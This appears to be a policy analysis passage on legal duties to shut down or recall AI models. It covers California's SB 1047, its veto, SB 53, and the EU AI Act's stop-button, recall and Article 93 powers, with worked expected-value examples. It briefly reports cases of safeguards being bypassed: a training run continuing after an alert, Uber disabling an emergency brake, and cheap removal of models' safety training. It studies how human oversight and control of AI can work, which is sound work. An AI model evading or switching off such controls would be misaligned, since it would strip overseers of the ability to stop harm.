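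The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by retraining a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Harm from a flattering chatbot or a faulty hiring program would not have counted as critical.

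The bill required the developer to describe in a safety protocol when it would shut the model down, and to publish the protocol with any secrets removed. But the developer could choose the conditions for a shutdown, and the bill set no time limit for a "prompt" one. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, so the state's attorney general would have had to go to court.

The duty began before training, so it would have applied to models that nobody outside the company could use yet. A power to recall products would not have helped in September 2026, when a training run at OpenAI continued for hours after an alert, because the model being trained was not yet a product.

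The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives another reason for acting early: someone may steal a model that its developer had decided to keep private. It also says that before Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overly cautious beside competitors' vehicles. If so, commercial pressure led Uber to disable a safeguard, and a duty to build an off switch therefore needs regular checks that the switch still works. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit by an outside firm from 2026.

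The bill would also have required companies that run very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines rented by any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. That could have stopped a large business from running a dangerous copy on rented machines, but not a criminal who rented a few chips.

A developer whose model lacked an off switch would not have faced a fine until the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could then have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, which are small compared with $500 million of damage. The attorney general could also have sued for damages, including punitive damages, which was a larger threat to a careless company.

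### The objection from developers of open weights

Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. During the debate, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Developers could meet this narrower duty, but it no longer covered the copies that are hardest to stop. A company that published a model's weights would have complied if it could turn off its own servers.

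After the change, these developers still had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm by modified versions, including many made by other people. They also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Removing a model's safety training can cost as little as $200, according to the Centre for Future Generations, so a developer could not have relied on that training alone. It would have needed something like the worst-case test that OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss.

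Open-weight developers were therefore right that the bill made releasing their largest models legally riskier, but the off switch was not the main reason. The added risk seems justified for a model that could help cause mass casualties, because the developer can no longer control the model after publishing it. The bill required only reasonable care, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

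An early draft of the bill would have ended the shutdown duty once a developer established that a model lacked hazardous abilities. Committee amendments removed an exemption of this kind, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The final duty applied to every covered model, even if its developer believed it was harmless. That protects people if the developer is wrong, but it also made the bill easier to attack as indiscriminate.

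### The governor's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill selected models by the cost and scale of their training. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

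His point about small models supports widening the bill rather than vetoing it, since the veto left models of every size without a shutdown duty. But a wider bill would have covered start-ups, which can less easily afford audits. His point about settings is sound for a program that does one job but weaker for a general model, which may summarise one person's emails and help another plan a cyberattack.

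Neither point is an argument against an off switch itself, and Newsom's message mentions neither the shutdown duty nor open weights. He accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Supporters of SB 1047 thought the veto was a gamble. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argued in a statement published by the California State Senate that catastrophic threats from AI may appear quickly. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by thezvi, adds that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. If that is right, compliance would have required little change from the leading developers, because several already had such policies. The off switch was one of the more specific duties, and a company that hosts its own model already has most of what it needs to build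 one.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which does not include the shutdown duty. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer does not have to include a shutdown plan in its published framework, but if it does, it must follow the plan.

### Stopping and recalling systems under the AI Act

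The AI Act has separate rules for systems and models. A *high-risk system* serves a sensitive purpose, such as ranking job applicants, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. A *general-purpose model*, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks, and companies build systems on top of it.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The safe state matters because stopping can cause harm, as it did when the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over. Overseers must also be able to override or reverse a single output. For example, a recruiter could put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the list, though this doesn't help if someone else already has the job.

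The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider (usually the developer) that has reason to think a high-risk system it has sold breaks the AI Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform the distributors. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further copies from reaching customers, while a recall also covers copies they already have.

This duty depends on a breach of the Act rather than on harm. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, national authorities can have a system recalled if its provider persistently fails to register it or supply technical documents. The system may be harmless, but an authority has little basis for judging that without the documents.

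For general-purpose models, *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the model poses a *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, the provider can offer to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make the offer binding and close the matter. This process allows milder measures than a recall, such as blocking one dangerous use.

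Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a company that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. This is a much stronger incentive than SB 1047's fines, though a company might still resist if it expected a recall to cost more than the fine.

The provider also has procedural rights under the EU's general law on product checks, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. Authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. According to Anthropic, the American order against Fable 5 did not include such detailed grounds. The European procedure makes a mistaken recall less likely, but a harmful model may stay available for two more weeks.

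### What the EU postponed

The Commission's power over general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from the same day, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Commission's power to request the recall of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2026 |
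| Stop function and duty to correct or recall, for sensitive uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI safety components in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The EU can already ask OpenAI to withdraw the model behind ChatGPT, but the AI Act does not yet require a hiring program to have a stop button.

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by saying that technical standards, official guidance and national authorities were not ready. They state that this had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs, for which they give no figure. They also had a political interest in the claim, since the law was meant to simplify the rules for business.

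The argument is reasonable for duties that depend on standards, such as formal conformity assessments, but weaker for the stop function. The maker of a hiring program doesn't need a European standard to let a recruiter switch it off. A safe halt is harder to define for a surgical robot, which could injure the patient if it stopped mid-cut. The legislators could have kept the stop duty for software whose failure simply leaves the work to a person, but they postponed whole sections of the Act.

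A grace period could also encourage companies to launch early. If a provider puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can generally keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Suppose one company launches a hiring program in November 2027, while a competitor spends two more months testing and launches after the duties begin. The first company can keep selling its program without a stop function, but the competitor must build one. The advantage may not last long, because AI products change often, but it gives the first company a reason to put off improvements.

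### Irreversibility in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that describes how developers of the most capable models can comply with the Act. Its safety chapter invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available data can't fully assess. Signatories accept that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates when identifying such risks, which could help them anticipate lock-in.

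The Code lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk. Irreversibility also affects how quickly a company must report an incident. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Fast reporting helps others protect themselves, but only after the irreversible harm has occurred.

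The more useful safeguard is that signatories must assess a model's risks before they put it on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes the next step as a "go/no-go" decision on whether to develop, release or use the model, based on whether the risks are acceptable. The Code doesn't make reversibility a condition of release, and each company sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. A company could therefore judge the risks of an irreversible release acceptable and go ahead.

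The European rules also have a gap where SB 1047 was strongest. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that neither the Code nor the Act covers models that a company trains and uses only for its own AI research. A developer could therefore run a dangerous model internally for months, and the Commission could not use its recall power.

### What a recall can reach

A recall of a hosted model can take effect within hours, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed, but the decision is likely to take longer. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has been responsible for most systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. If a national authority asks the Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

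If each period in the example lasts a year, four extra months of a harmful system add 10 to the harm. Reversible deployment is then worth 8 (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40), no better than waiting. Four months is a maximum, and the company might stop the system sooner on its own, but an office that regularly took four months would remove most of the safety advantage of a hosted model.

A model that other companies have built into their products can take longer to recall. If a hospital's letter-writing program sends every request to the developer's servers, the developer can end the service at once, leaving staff to write the letters themselves. If the product contains its own copy of the model, as an offline translation device might, the developer has to ask the manufacturer to replace it, and the manufacturer has to reach every customer. Waymo owned its cars and still needed 18 days to correct its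 school-bus software on all of them. A manufacturer whose devices are in people's homes will probably take longer and miss some of them.

A recall of published weights would not reach private copies, so the Commission would have to act before publication. BCLP reports that signatories of the Code must send the AI Office a risk report before they put a model on the market. If the report arrives the day before launch, the office can't give the company the usual 10 working days to respond before the weights are public. For open weights, a fixed interval between the report and the launch would be more useful than a stronger recall power. It would delay the launch by a few weeks, about as long as Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3.

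The 2026 amendments also allow for a developer's loss of control. They ban systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. If users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, for instance as open source. SB 1047 made a similar allowance. A law can't sensibly require the impossible, but these allowances mean that a developer can reduce its duties after launch by publishing a model's weights. Stricter duties before publication would remove that advantage for developers.

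### Whether a common duty helps the firm that waits

A common duty to build an off switch spreads the cost over every firm it covers but, as in the races described earlier, doesn't make anyone wait. A recall power helps the firm that waits a little more. In the example, a firm that loses a share s of its later gain by waiting values waiting at 8 × (1 − s). Suppose a rival launches first, and the regulator recalls the rival's system if it proves harmful, which happens with probability 0.2. If the safety of the two systems is unrelated and the rival's customers are then free to switch, waiting is worth

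8 × (1 − 0.8s).

With the recall power, the firm prefers waiting to irreversible deployment as long as it would lose less than 62.5% of its later gain to a safe rival, compared with 50% without it. But in four cases out of five, the rival's system is safe and the rival keeps the customers it won. Only a rule that makes every firm wait, such as the legal waiting period Amodei proposes, directly removes the disadvantage of waiting.

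The AI Act governs only models on the European market, so a company can launch in the United States first and use the revenue to improve its model. A developer that delays its launch everywhere loses American customers to that company, and European customers who would have benefited from the model wait in either case.
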